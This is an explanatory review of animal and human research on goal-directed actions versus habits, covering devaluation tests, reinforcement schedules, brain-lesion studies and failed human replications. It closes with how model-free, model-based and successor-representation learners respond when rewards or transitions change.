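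In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sucrose in a single session and then made them ill. In the next test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted sucrose again in between. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness had made sucrose taste bad, but that the rats could not know this until they tasted it again. If the rats had already learned that sucrose makes them sick, they should have pressed less even without tasting it again.

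This learning is easy to miss in an ordinary devaluation experiment, because the procedure already includes it. When an experimenter pairs a food with illness several times, the rat tastes the food again at the second pairing. When the experimenter devalues the food by satiety instead, the rat is still eating it as it becomes full.

Rescorla disputed whether rats had to taste a devalued outcome again before they would work less for it. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, he trained rats to press a lever for one outcome and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the outcomes with illness once. The rats did less of the action that had earned that outcome, although they had not tasted it again.

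Balleine and colleagues think a difference in the apparatus explains the disagreement. In most of their experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Without another taste of the food, illness reduced panel-pushing but not lever-pressing. Rescorla's chambers did not require a panel push, so pressing or pulling was the last thing his rats did before reaching the food. The two-action experiment with 16 rats tested this idea, with the later action in place of the panel push. In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill immediately after the sucrose session, then gave half of them sucrose and half water. Tasting the sucrose again reduced the earlier action and had no effect on the later one.

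Balleine and colleagues suggest that the action closest to the food is partly under Pavlovian control, which responds directly to a change in the food's value, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned from experience. If so, a rat that immediately does less of the action closest to a devalued food may not be showing a goal-directed change. The earlier action would be a better test, once the rat has tasted the food again.

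The salt-deprived rats in the previous section seem to contradict this theory. They pressed more if pressing had earned them a sodium solution, although they had never tasted it while short of salt. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses a similar conflict, in which rats behaved as if they already knew that salty water would be good when they needed salt. *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, the 1994 paper in which Dickinson and Balleine set out their theory, allows for this. Stimuli associated with an outcome can make an animal more active when it needs that outcome, even if it has never had the outcome in that state. Burton and Balleine count salt among these Pavlovian effects. The salt experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the rats pressed to get sodium.

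### Changing what the lever does

All these experiments test what a rat wants. Contingency degradation instead tests what the rat believes about the lever, by giving the rat some food it hasn't pressed for.

The rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* had learned to press a lever five times for each reward. During three days of degradation, each session had ten trials in which five presses still earned a reward. The rats also got a free reward in each interval between trials, so about half of their rewards no longer depended on pressing. The experimenters compared how much the rats pressed in unrewarded tests before and after these three days.

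Free food could also reduce pressing because it makes a rat less hungry and may encourage it to wait by the food tray. Training the rats to perform two actions for two outcomes helps control for these effects too. If pressing earns pellets and pulling a chain earns sucrose, the experimenter can give away only pellets. Being full or waiting at the tray should then reduce both actions, but the free pellets make only pressing less useful for getting its outcome. A rat that knows what each action causes should therefore reduce pressing more than pulling.

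In an omission test, each press cancels or delays food that would otherwise have come. If a rat has a 0.1 chance of food in each second without a press and no chance in a second with one, ΔP is −0.1, so pressing makes food less likely. A rat that understands this should stop pressing. Experimenters usually compare this rat with a second one that gets food at the same moments but whose presses have no effect. Both rats eat the same amount, so fullness cannot explain why one presses less.

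The omission test is better at identifying Pavlovian responses, such as the pigeon's pecking at a light, than at separating goal-directed actions from habits. Because presses are never followed directly by food, a habit that depends on reward should also weaken, and faster than in the comparison rat, whose presses are sometimes followed by food by chance. A quick drop in pressing is better evidence of goal-directed control than a slow one, but how quick it must be depends on how fast habits weaken. Degradation with free food has less of this problem, because pressing still earns food. Neither test separates learning from testing as completely as devaluation does, because an experimenter can change a food's value while the lever is out of the chamber, but a rat can usually learn that the lever works differently only by pressing it or not pressing it and seeing what happens.

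## When does an animal's action stop following the value of its outcome?

In the earliest studies, rats pressed a lever for food just as much after the food had lost its value. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, list three such studies between 1974 and 1980. In 1981, however, Adams and Dickinson found that rats pressed less after the food was devalued. One difference from the earlier studies was the schedule, the rule that decides which presses earn food. In 1982, Adams found that the amount of practice could matter too.

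### A hundred rewards or five hundred

In a 1982 experiment, Adams rewarded some rats with food for each of 100 lever presses and others for each of 500. He then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the food by pairing it with illness, and tested all the rats without reward. The rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it after 100 rewarded presses, but the aversion made no difference after 500.

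Ignorance of the link between pressing and food is unlikely to explain this, because the second group had five times as much evidence of the link as the first. The usual interpretation is that long practice had turned pressing into a habit. Psychologists call this the overtraining effect.

### Ratio and interval schedules

On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of earning food. On an interval schedule, presses earn nothing until some time has passed, after which the next press earns food. Perez and Dickinson compare this to nectar, which takes time to return after an animal uses it up.

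The two schedules differ in how much a rat gains by pressing faster. Let B be the number of presses per minute and Y the number of rewards per minute. On a ratio schedule where each press pays with probability n,

Y = nB

On an interval schedule with an average interval of t minutes, a common approximation is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where a depends on how the animal spaces its presses. If the presses come at random moments, a is 1, because the average time between rewards is then the interval plus the average wait for the next press. The table compares a ratio schedule that rewards one press in 20 with an interval schedule of one minute.

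| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, ratio | Rewards per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.98 |

At 20 presses a minute, the two schedules deliver rewards at almost the same rate. If a rat then presses twice as fast, it gets twice as many rewards per minute on the ratio schedule but almost no more on the interval schedule.

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules in 1983. In one comparison, they gave each rat on a ratio schedule the same chance of reward per press as a partner on an interval schedule. In another, they matched the number of rewards per minute. Both times, pairing the food with illness reduced pressing in the ratio rats but not in the interval rats. The interval rats had therefore not become insensitive to the food's value simply because their presses were rewarded less often or because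 they received less food.

Several laboratories have since repeated the result, often in mice. *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, one replication that Perez and Dickinson cite, trained mice for 14 days. By the end, one group earned a reward for every 20 presses on average, and the other was on a 60-second interval schedule.

### Does the rat notice that pressing faster pays?

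Dickinson proposed in 1985 that interval schedules and long practice make actions habitual for the same reason. On his theory, an action is goal-directed while the animal experiences a correlation between how fast it responds and how often the outcome arrives. Interval schedules provide little of this correlation from the start. With long practice, the animal comes to press at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences faster pressing bringing more food.

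Perez and Dickinson turned this into a mathematical model. The simulated rat divides recent time into samples, 20 of them lasting 20 seconds each, and remembers the number of presses (b) and rewards (r) in each. It then calculates the ordinary correlation coefficient, the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations:

correlation = cov(b, r) / (s_b × s_r)

Suppose four samples contain 2, 6, 10 and 14 presses. On a ratio schedule, they might contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 rewards, which gives a correlation of 0.95 between presses and rewards. On an interval schedule, they might contain 1, 0, 0 and 1 rewards, which gives a correlation of zero.

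The correlation, averaged with earlier values, sets the goal-directed strength of the response, g. A separate habit strength, h, rises when a press earns a reward that the rat did not fully expect and falls when a press earns nothing. The chance of pressing increases with the total

I × g + h

where I is 1 while the outcome is valued and 0 once it is devalued. If g is 0.4 and h is 0.2, devaluation lowers the total from 0.6 to 0.2, and the rat presses less but does not stop. Perez and Dickinson added the two strengths together because of a detail in the 1983 results. After devaluation, the ratio rats pressed about as much as the interval rats, as if both groups had the same amount of habit and only the ratio rats had something more to lose.

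In the simulations, g reaches about 0.4 by the third session on a ratio schedule, then declines with more sessions. On a matched interval schedule, it stays near zero. The model also fits a 2010 experiment by DeRusso and colleagues, in which long training on random intervals produced habits but long training on fixed intervals did not. On fixed intervals, animals pause after each reward and speed up as the next one approaches, so their response rate keeps varying along with the rewards.

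### Evidence against the correlation theory

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, tested the theory by varying the action-outcome correlation. Their first experiment used interval schedules that gave some rats a strong correlation and others a weak one, and both groups responded to devaluation. The second experiment repeated the comparison with food available less often, and neither group responded to devaluation. In these experiments, sensitivity to devaluation depended on how often food was available rather than on the correlation.

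The third experiment confirmed the effect of reward frequency. In Watson and colleagues' summary, rats adjusted to devaluation when food became available every 10 seconds on average but not when it became available every 45 seconds. Garr and colleagues also found that extensive training on such schedules led to goal-directed action, the opposite of the overtraining effect. In a fourth experiment, as in DeRusso's, goal-directed control was stronger and appeared sooner on fixed intervals, but rats on random intervals also showed it after long training.

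Suggesting that rats track the correlation over a different stretch of time than the experimenters had in mind does little to defend Perez and Dickinson's version of the theory, because the correlation hardly changed when they varied the sample length from 10 to 120 seconds. They also acknowledge that their model wrongly predicts that rats on ratio and interval schedules will press equally fast after long training, once habit controls pressing in both groups. In fact, ratio rats continue to press faster.

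Garr and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to devaluation may depend on how uncertain the timing of the reward is, how closely the reward follows the action, and how likely each action is to earn it. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain all the results. In a 2018 experiment by Thrailkill and colleagues, rats pressed a lever while a tone was playing, and only those with the more predictable reward became insensitive to devaluation. The difference between ratio and interval schedules is much better established than any explanation of it.

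### Two actions for two outcomes

In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson tested whether learning two actions for two outcomes protects rats from forming a habit. They trained one group with two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. Another group earned one of these foods by pressing a single lever and got the other for free. After 20 sessions, the experimenters paired one food with illness. The rats with two levers pressed much less on the lever that had earned that food. The rats with one lever pressed just as much whether the illness had followed the food they earned or the food they got for free.

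The rats trained with two levers adjusted their pressing to the food's value even when only one lever was present at the test. The difference must therefore have come from training, not from having a choice at the test.

The correlation theory can explain this. The rats moved between levers about every ten seconds, so for each lever, periods with no presses and none of its food alternated with periods with both. The theory also predicts that the protection disappears if both levers earn the same food, because that food then keeps arriving whichever lever the rat is using. Consistent with this, Holland found in 2004 that after long training, rats whose two actions earned different outcomes were sensitive to devaluation, while rats whose two actions earned the same outcome were not.

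Watson and colleagues offer another possible explanation. When a rat learns two actions in one chamber, the chamber is associated with both, so it cannot trigger either one in particular. The two foods, however, are easy to tell apart. If this explanation is right, giving each action its own signal should allow habits to form, and there is some evidence that it does. Two studies by Faure and colleagues used such signals and found insensitivity to devaluation in rats trained on two actions. In a 2013 maze experiment by Smith and Graybiel, a tone signalled whether to turn towards chocolate or sucrose, and after extended training the rats kept running to the food that had made them ill.

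A clear signal can also make habits form sooner when there is only one action. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the signal was the lever entering the chamber at the start of each trial. After one session, the 13 rats pressed less for a food they had just eaten. By the sixth session, eating the food beforehand no longer reduced their pressing.

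### What brain damage adds

Experiments that damage particular brain regions make it harder to defend the idea that a single process controls pressing. On this view, pressing always depends on what the rat expects to get, and practice only makes the rat slower to take account of a change. This could explain the experiments so far, which compare animals with different training.

In 2003, Killcross and Coutureau studied two neighbouring parts of the rat's prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic and infralimbic areas. Each rat learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose, in separate sessions. The rats had much more training on one lever, which used an interval schedule, than on the other, which used a ratio schedule. Undamaged rats adjusted to devaluation only on the less practised lever. Rats with prelimbic damage adjusted on neither lever, and rats with infralimbic damage adjusted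 on both.

Yin and colleagues found a similar contrast in the dorsal striatum, a brain structure that helps to select actions. In 2004 they trained rats on one lever with an interval schedule, which made undamaged rats insensitive to devaluation. Rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, remained sensitive. In 2005 they used two levers, two foods and a ratio schedule, which kept undamaged rats sensitive. Rats with damage to the back of the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part, were insensitive. Watson and colleagues list these results and similar ones for the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and reward.

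| Damaged region | Undamaged rats adjusted to devaluation? | Damaged rats adjusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | On the less practised lever only | On neither lever |
| Infralimbic cortex | On the less practised lever only | On both levers |
| Dorsomedial striatum, posterior | Yes | No |
| Dorsolateral striatum | No | Yes |
| Basolateral amygdala | Yes | No |
| Central amygdala, anterior | No | Yes |

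Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one region disrupts one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Either result would be weaker evidence alone. Rats that stop adjusting after prelimbic damage may just be confused, as they could be after many kinds of injury. But confusion can't explain why rats with infralimbic damage adjust better than healthy rats. These rats must have known which food the well-practised lever earned, and in healthy rats something else must have kept that knowledge from controlling the lever.

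Rats with dorsomedial damage continue to press even though they no longer use the food's value. This is hard to explain if there is a single process, with one region increasing the influence of the outcome's value and another reducing it. If pressing came only from wanting the food, these rats should have stopped, or at least pressed far less. Pressing seems able to continue with either process impaired, as one would expect if there are two.

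Yin's two experiments differed in the number of levers, the schedule and the method of devaluation, so their results are hard to compare directly. Gremel and Costa (2013) removed most of these differences. Their mice pressed a lever for the same food in two settings, with an interval schedule in one and a ratio schedule in the other. Undamaged mice adjusted to devaluation only in the ratio setting. Mice with dorsomedial damage adjusted in neither setting, and mice with dorsolateral damage adjusted in both. The undamaged mice also show that one animal can perform nearly the same action habitually in one setting and for a goal in another.

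The timing of the damage matters too. Liljeholm, Dunne and O'Doherty (2015), in *Differentiating neural systems mediating the acquisition vs. expression*, point out that Yin's group damaged the dorsolateral striatum before training, which may have prevented a habit from forming. In some experiments, researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex after training, and habitual performance broke down. This suggests that the older, goal-directed knowledge had survived the formation of the habit.

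### Habits in head-fixed mice

In the 2026 study *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum only during the tests. They held each mouse's head still so that later experiments could follow the same brain cells under a microscope as a habit develops. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. At first, every press earned a drink, until the mice reached 50 presses in an hour on two consecutive days, which took about five days on average. They then spent one day on a 15-second interval schedule before moving to a 30-second one, where one group trained for two days and the other for seven.

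In the first comparison, of 27 mice, the briefly trained group pressed much less after drinking the flavour it had earned than after drinking the other flavour. The overtrained group showed no reliable difference (p = 0.63). Manusky and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found that devaluation affected them very differently (F(1,25) = 29.57). This is better evidence than the overtrained group's result alone, which could just mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect.

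The mice then had an omission test, in which the drink came every 20 seconds unless they pressed, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks. They also pressed more in a ten-minute unrewarded test the next day.

In a second comparison of 39 mice, some had a virus that made cells in the dorsolateral striatum less active in response to a drug. Control mice received the same drug and a virus without this effect. Among the overtrained mice, the controls again ignored devaluation (p = 0.26), but those with a silenced dorsolateral striatum pressed less for the devalued flavour (p = 0.01). They also pressed less in the omission test and earned more drinks. Silencing the region did not stop briefly trained mice from adjusting.

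The drug must have interfered with the habit's expression rather than its formation, because the mice had already finished training. The mice could then act on what they still knew about the drink. The study did not silence the dorsomedial striatum, so it provides only half of a double dissociation. Its two comparisons are also not independent, because Manusky and colleagues included control mice from the second comparison in the first.

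### How dependable is the overtraining effect?

The head-fixed mice became insensitive to devaluation after only five extra days, but other animals have remained sensitive after far more practice. Jonkman and colleagues reported in 2010 that rats still adjusted to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule, which rewarded one press in three on average. They pressed less after drinking alcohol beforehand, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Between the two tests, some rats became less sensitive and others became more sensitive. The rats may have pressed less because the alcohol made them sleepy, though the experimenters also tried a weaker solution to reduce that risk.

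Sensitivity to devaluation does not always decline steadily with training. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days on a 60-second interval schedule, with 10 or 11 rats in each group. Only the rats trained for 8 days adjusted to devaluation. The rats trained for 2 days had had little time to form a habit, so they probably failed to adjust for another reason, such as not yet having learned what the lever earned. Whether practice appears to make rats more or less goal-directed can therefore depend on which training durations an experimenter compares.

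Several laboratories, including Holland's and Killcross and Coutureau's, have independently found the overtraining effect, so it is unlikely to be an accident of Adams's experiment. But Watson and colleagues report that the effect has been hard to replicate on ratio schedules, which Adams used. They also warn that many animal studies are too small to support conclusions from null results. Habits appear most reliably when an animal has one action and one outcome, works on an interval schedule with infrequent rewards, and learns to dislike the food through illness in the training chamber. Outside those conditions, hundreds of rewarded presses are not good evidence that a rodent has stopped acting for the outcome. Producing habits through practice has been even harder in experiments with people.

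## Why do devaluation tests seldom find habits in people?

For nearly a decade, one experiment was the only published evidence that practice makes people ignore devaluation. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) adapted the rat procedure for 32 people in a brain scanner. Abstract patterns on a screen signalled which of four buttons to press, and pressing it earned M&Ms or Fritos (corn chips) to eat afterwards. A reward became available every ten seconds on average. Half the participants had two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the others had four a day for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test in which pressing earned nothing.

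The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group pressed about as much for it as for the other snack. Ratings of the eaten snack fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a difference in average satiety cannot explain the result. In the three-day group, part of the putamen, which is thought to correspond to the rat's dorsolateral striatum, also came to respond more strongly to the patterns. These results looked much like the overtraining effect in rats, but the groups had only 16 and 15 people after Tricomi and colleagues excluded an outlier.

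### More practice, same result

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce habits through longer training.

| People | What a correct response did | Amounts of training compared | How it lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Cancelled a shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected that wrist's electrodes |
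| 72 | Cancelled a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed that earpiece |
| 43 | Earned a particular coin | 32 or 160 trials per picture | Experimenters said the coin now cost points |
| 64 | Earned M&Ms or Fritos | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill |
| 51 | Earned M&Ms or popcorn | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill |

In all five experiments, people responded less when the outcome had lost its value, and longer training did not reliably change this. In one experiment, after the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, while responses to the signal for the other wrist fell by 2. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but the people with 96 trials per signal adjusted at least as well as those with 48.

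The coin experiment used a slips-of-action task, which is designed to set habits against goals. Participants first learned whether to press left or right for each picture to earn its coin. After announcing a "stock market crash", the experimenters showed which coins had become costly and then presented the pictures for one second each. Participants had to respond to pictures whose coins still paid and hold back for the rest. A response for a costly coin counted as a slip. The 43 participants slipped no more often with pictures they had practised for three days than with those they had practised for one day.

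The last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure outside a scanner, one in New York and one in Amsterdam. By the end of training in New York, the three-day group had pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897. From training to test, the one-day group's pressing rose by 0.42 presses a second for the valued snack and fell by 0.24 for the devalued one, a difference of 0.66. The difference was 0.84 in the three-day group, so extra practice had not made them less sensitive to devaluation.

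Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty then joined a larger, preregistered attempt, reported by Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*. It tested more than 300 people in four laboratories, and none of the laboratories found a reliable effect of training duration on sensitivity to devaluation. In 2023, Gera and colleagues moved the experiment back into a scanner, in case noise and stress had contributed to the original result, and again found no effect.

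Other procedures have rarely found habits in people either. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* found that five times as much avoidance training in one session made no difference to the results of a later devaluation test. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports a similar failure with contingency degradation after three days of training.

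Laboratory training may be too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presents a procedure that did induce habits, and points out that laboratories usually pack practice into a few long sessions, while everyday habits build up over weeks in familiar surroundings.

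### Did habits form in a day, or did people still want the snack?

The averages concealed large differences between people. Pool and colleagues gave each person a score for how much devaluation had changed their pressing:

score = (change in pressing for the valued snack) − (change in pressing for the devalued snack)

If someone presses four times a second for both snacks in training, and at test still presses four times a second for the valued snack but only once for the devalued one, the score is 0 − (−3) = 3. Someone who keeps pressing equally for both scores zero. A clustering method divided the participants into two groups, and the group that scored around zero contained most of the participants, whether they had trained for one day or three.

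Pool and colleagues suggested that the task produces habits in many people within one day, so two more days add little. Gera and colleagues found similar clusters and drew the same conclusion. In Pool and colleagues' exploratory analyses, people low in anxiety-like stress seemed to become habitual with training, while highly stressed people already seemed habitual after the shorter training.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many participants kept pressing because they still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test, so they could save it for later. They might also have thought that earning more was the point of the experiment, or have stopped eating early out of embarrassment. The New York participants ate between 2 and 144 grams of the snack, so "eating their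 fill" clearly meant different things to different people. In an earlier study, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted still worked for cigarettes, apparently because they knew they would want them later.

The one-day explanation also requires habits to form very quickly. The shorter training lasted sixteen minutes, including rests, so participants earned fewer than a hundred rewards on average. Adams's rats were still sensitive to devaluation after a hundred rewards. The participants also learned two actions for two outcomes, which usually keeps rats goal-directed, although giving each action its own signal may weaken this effect. And if habits strengthen with repetition, a good test should still detect stronger habits after six times as much practice.

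### When gold costs money

To test their explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Pressing earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added equally to a final payment of up to €15. After training, participants read that one of the two would reduce the payment. Unlike a snack, an outcome that costs money is not worth saving for later. If people in the earlier studies had kept pressing because they still wanted the food, far fewer should keep pressing in this one.

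The experimenters recruited 123 students and excluded 16 who had not learned which pattern earned which outcome. Of the remaining 107, 55 trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. Both groups pressed much less for the outcome that now cost money, and the amount of training again made no reliable difference (p = 0.166).

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed cluster. They found two clusters. The larger one, with 71 people, adjusted strongly to devaluation, and most of the other 36 people also adjusted, but less. The strongly adjusting cluster included 77% of the three-day group and 56% of the one-day group, the opposite of what one would expect if practice produced habits. The researchers suspect that people with more practice understood the task better and were less confused by the announcement.

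Participants who gave the two outcomes more similar pleasantness ratings before the test tended to adjust their pressing less (a rank correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the two earlier snack studies. People whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen less, relative to the other snack, tended to adjust less, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues'. The drop in their hunger did not predict how much they adjusted.

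These correlations are modest, since one of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in people's rankings and one of 0.20 for about 4%. Ratings are a crude measure of wanting, which probably makes the link look weaker than it is, but the data don't show that everyone who kept pressing still wanted the outcome. The analyses of this link were exploratory. Money also differs from food in other ways, and the experiment had no comparison group that ate snacks. A warning about losing money might help people suppress a real habit.

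Some people also ended up in the less sensitive cluster only because of how the score works. Someone who presses 0.2 times a second for each outcome during training, then stops completely for the devalued one, has adjusted perfectly but scores only 0.2. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found participants who never pressed for the costly outcome during the test and still counted as "outcome-insensitive". The devaluation index used for the head-fixed mice would avoid this mistake, because these people would score 0 on it.

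### Responding before there is time to think

Even a perfect devaluation might not reveal a habit if people have time to stop themselves. In the snack experiments, each pattern stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and participants pressed at their own pace. De Wit and colleagues concluded that current human devaluation tests mostly measure goal-directed control. People who plan well in a separate decision task also adjust better to devaluation, but a measure of model-free learning from the same task does not predict this adjustment.

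In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues published a way to control how long people have to prepare a response. Participants learned the correct response to each of four stimuli, practising for either one session or several days. The experimenters then changed the correct responses to two of the stimuli and let participants learn the new ones. In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond exactly on the fourth. The stimulus appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, sometimes leaving plenty of time and sometimes only a fraction of a second.

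People with more practice made the old response more often than people with less practice when they had little time to respond, but not when they had longer. This effect of practice had not been found in the devaluation experiments. It fits the idea that a habit prepares a response quickly and slower goal-directed control then replaces it. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a similar result in a task where people switched between two sets of learned behaviours. Heavily practised behaviours intruded more at response times of about half a second to a second, but hardly at all at 2.5 to 3 seconds.

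Hardwick's task, however, changes which response is correct, not the value of the outcome. It shows that a stimulus can trigger an old response against a person's intentions, but not that the person would keep making that response for an outcome they no longer wanted.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same training, then tested one with devaluation and the other with response remapping, in which the correct responses change. Participants played a character called Sam, who contacted organisations by phone or bicycle to meet people or spend time in nature. They practised for six days, completing 1,440 trials. In the test, they had to respond on the third of three tones, with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. The 29 people in the devaluation group learned that Sam had become bored with either people or nature, and had to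 avoid contacting organisations that led to it. The 28 people in the remapping group learned that two organisations now wanted Sam to contact them the other way.

As expected, remapping made people less accurate when they had little time to prepare. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, they were right on 89% of trials where the response had stayed the same but only 64% where it had changed. With more time, they made far fewer old responses. In the devaluation group, presses for the unwanted outcome did not fall with more time. They rose slightly, though much of the rise came from two people who did the opposite of what the instructions required.

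One reason for the difference is that people under time pressure often fail to respond at all. In a devaluation test, not responding is the correct answer for an unwanted outcome, so hurrying people can hide a habit. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index that compares pressing for the two outcomes:

habit index = 1 − (P(press | valued) − P(press | devalued))

With the least time, people pressed on about 79% of valued trials and 17% of devalued ones, which gives an index of about 0.38. With the most time, the index fell to about 0.32. The equivalent index for remapping fell much further, from 0.50 to about 0.10. Time pressure may therefore reveal a little habit in a devaluation test, but much less than in remapping. The experiment had no group with less training, so it cannot show that practice caused the slips in either test.

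People can make slips after very little practice. Wood and Mitchell (2025), in *Action Slips*, trained students to move a joystick one way on a green screen and the other way on a blue one, earning points towards different foods. In the test, students saw a food before the colour appeared and had to make the movement that had earned that food, whatever the colour. They made more mistakes when the colour had been paired with the opposite movement, but this effect did not differ reliably between 66 students who had trained for 24 trials and 66 who had trained for 240. In another experiment, 62 students were shown both foods in the test, with a cross through the one that was now worthless, and the colour had no reliable effect. A slip can apparently come from a newly learned association, and making the change in value obvious can be enough to prevent it.

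### Checking each person separately

Rafei and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked whether participants had stopped wanting the outcome that bored Sam. Participants also began to forget which organisation led to which outcome, and their scores on a memory test fell from 93% in the first session to 79% in the last. Someone who confuses the two outcomes may press for the wrong one while still pursuing the right goal. The experimenters corrected mistakes before the devaluation test, but participants who had remembered the outcomes poorly still tended to do worse on it.

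An average drop in liking does not show that an outcome lost its value for everyone. Tricomi and colleagues, de Wit and colleagues, and Pool and colleagues all found such a drop, but it would appear even if a minority had lost their appetite completely and the rest had hardly changed. An experimenter needs to check that the individual rat, person or artificial agent knows what its action produces and no longer wants that outcome before calling the action a habit.

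The check also has to use something other than the trained action, because an experimenter who assumed that devaluation had failed in everyone who kept pressing would never find a habit. People can rate the outcomes or choose between them just before the test. A free choice is probably the better measure, because someone can rate a snack as unpleasant to please the experimenter and still choose it.

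## How do different reinforcement learners respond when an outcome changes value?

Researchers have to infer from behaviour what a rat or a student has learned about an outcome, but they can read every number a simulated learner stores and predict how it will respond when the outcome changes value. The response depends on what the learner stores. A model-free learner stores the value of each state, while a model-based learner stores which states lead to which. A learner with a successor representation stores how often it expects to visit each state in the future, so it adapts easily to some changes but not to others.

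Suppose a learner can start in state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which gives a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which gives a reward of 1. Once the learner has practised both paths, the researcher changes either the rewards or the paths, but not both, and lets it start only from states 3 and 4. In reward revaluation, the researcher swaps the rewards, so state 5 gives 1 and state 6 gives 10. In transition revaluation, the researcher swaps the paths, so state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5.

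Either change makes state 2 the better start. But the learner has not revisited states 1 and 2 since the change, so to choose correctly it has to combine what it learned before the change with what it learned afterwards. Outcome devaluation and latent learning are reward revaluations, while contingency degradation and blocking a path in a maze change the transitions.

### Storing values

Temporal-difference learning is a common model-free method. Each time the learner moves from a state s to the next state s′, it calculates a prediction error, δ, and uses it to adjust the stored value of s:

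δ = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s) and V(s′) are the stored values of states s and s′. The discount factor γ and the learning rate α are both between 0 and 1. γ sets how much a reward counts after one step of delay, and α sets how far the learner moves its old estimate towards the new one. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and V(s) rises.

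The table shows the learner taking the path that leads to a reward of 10. All values start at zero, α is 0.5, and γ is 1, so delay doesn't reduce a reward's value.

| Trips completed | V(1) | V(3) | V(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The reward affects the value of one more state with each trip, because the learner updates each state's value using only the state after it. States 2, 4 and 6 all reach a value of 1 in the same way.

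Now the rewards swap, and the learner starts from states 3 and 4. V(3) falls to 1 and V(4) rises to 10. V(1) remains at 10 and V(2) at 1, because the learner updates a state's value only when it leaves that state. At the test it therefore chooses state 1, although state 2 now leads to the larger reward. It makes the same mistake if the paths swap instead of the rewards.

### Calculating values from a model

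A model-based learner calculates values from its stored rewards and transition probabilities with the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) × V(s′)

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum covers every possible next state, and maxₐ means the learner uses the action with the highest total. The same equation gives the value of the next state, so the calculation can continue through any number of steps.

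In the example, every state leads to only one other, so the learner adds up the rewards along the path. After reward revaluation, it calculates V(1) = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and V(2) = 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. After transition revaluation, it has replaced the link from 3 to 5 with one from 3 to 6, and the link from 4 to 6 with one from 4 to 5. The sums are the same, so it chooses state 2 both times.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation. One standard method, value iteration, applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing much. The work in each round grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*). With four actions and a thousand states, that is about four million steps a round.

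### Storing expected visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which avoids most of this computation. The learner stores a table, M, whose entry M(s,x) is the number of times it expects to be in state x if it starts from state s, with later visits discounted:

M(s,x) = expected value of [s₀ = x] + γ[s₁ = x] + γ²[s₂ = x] + …

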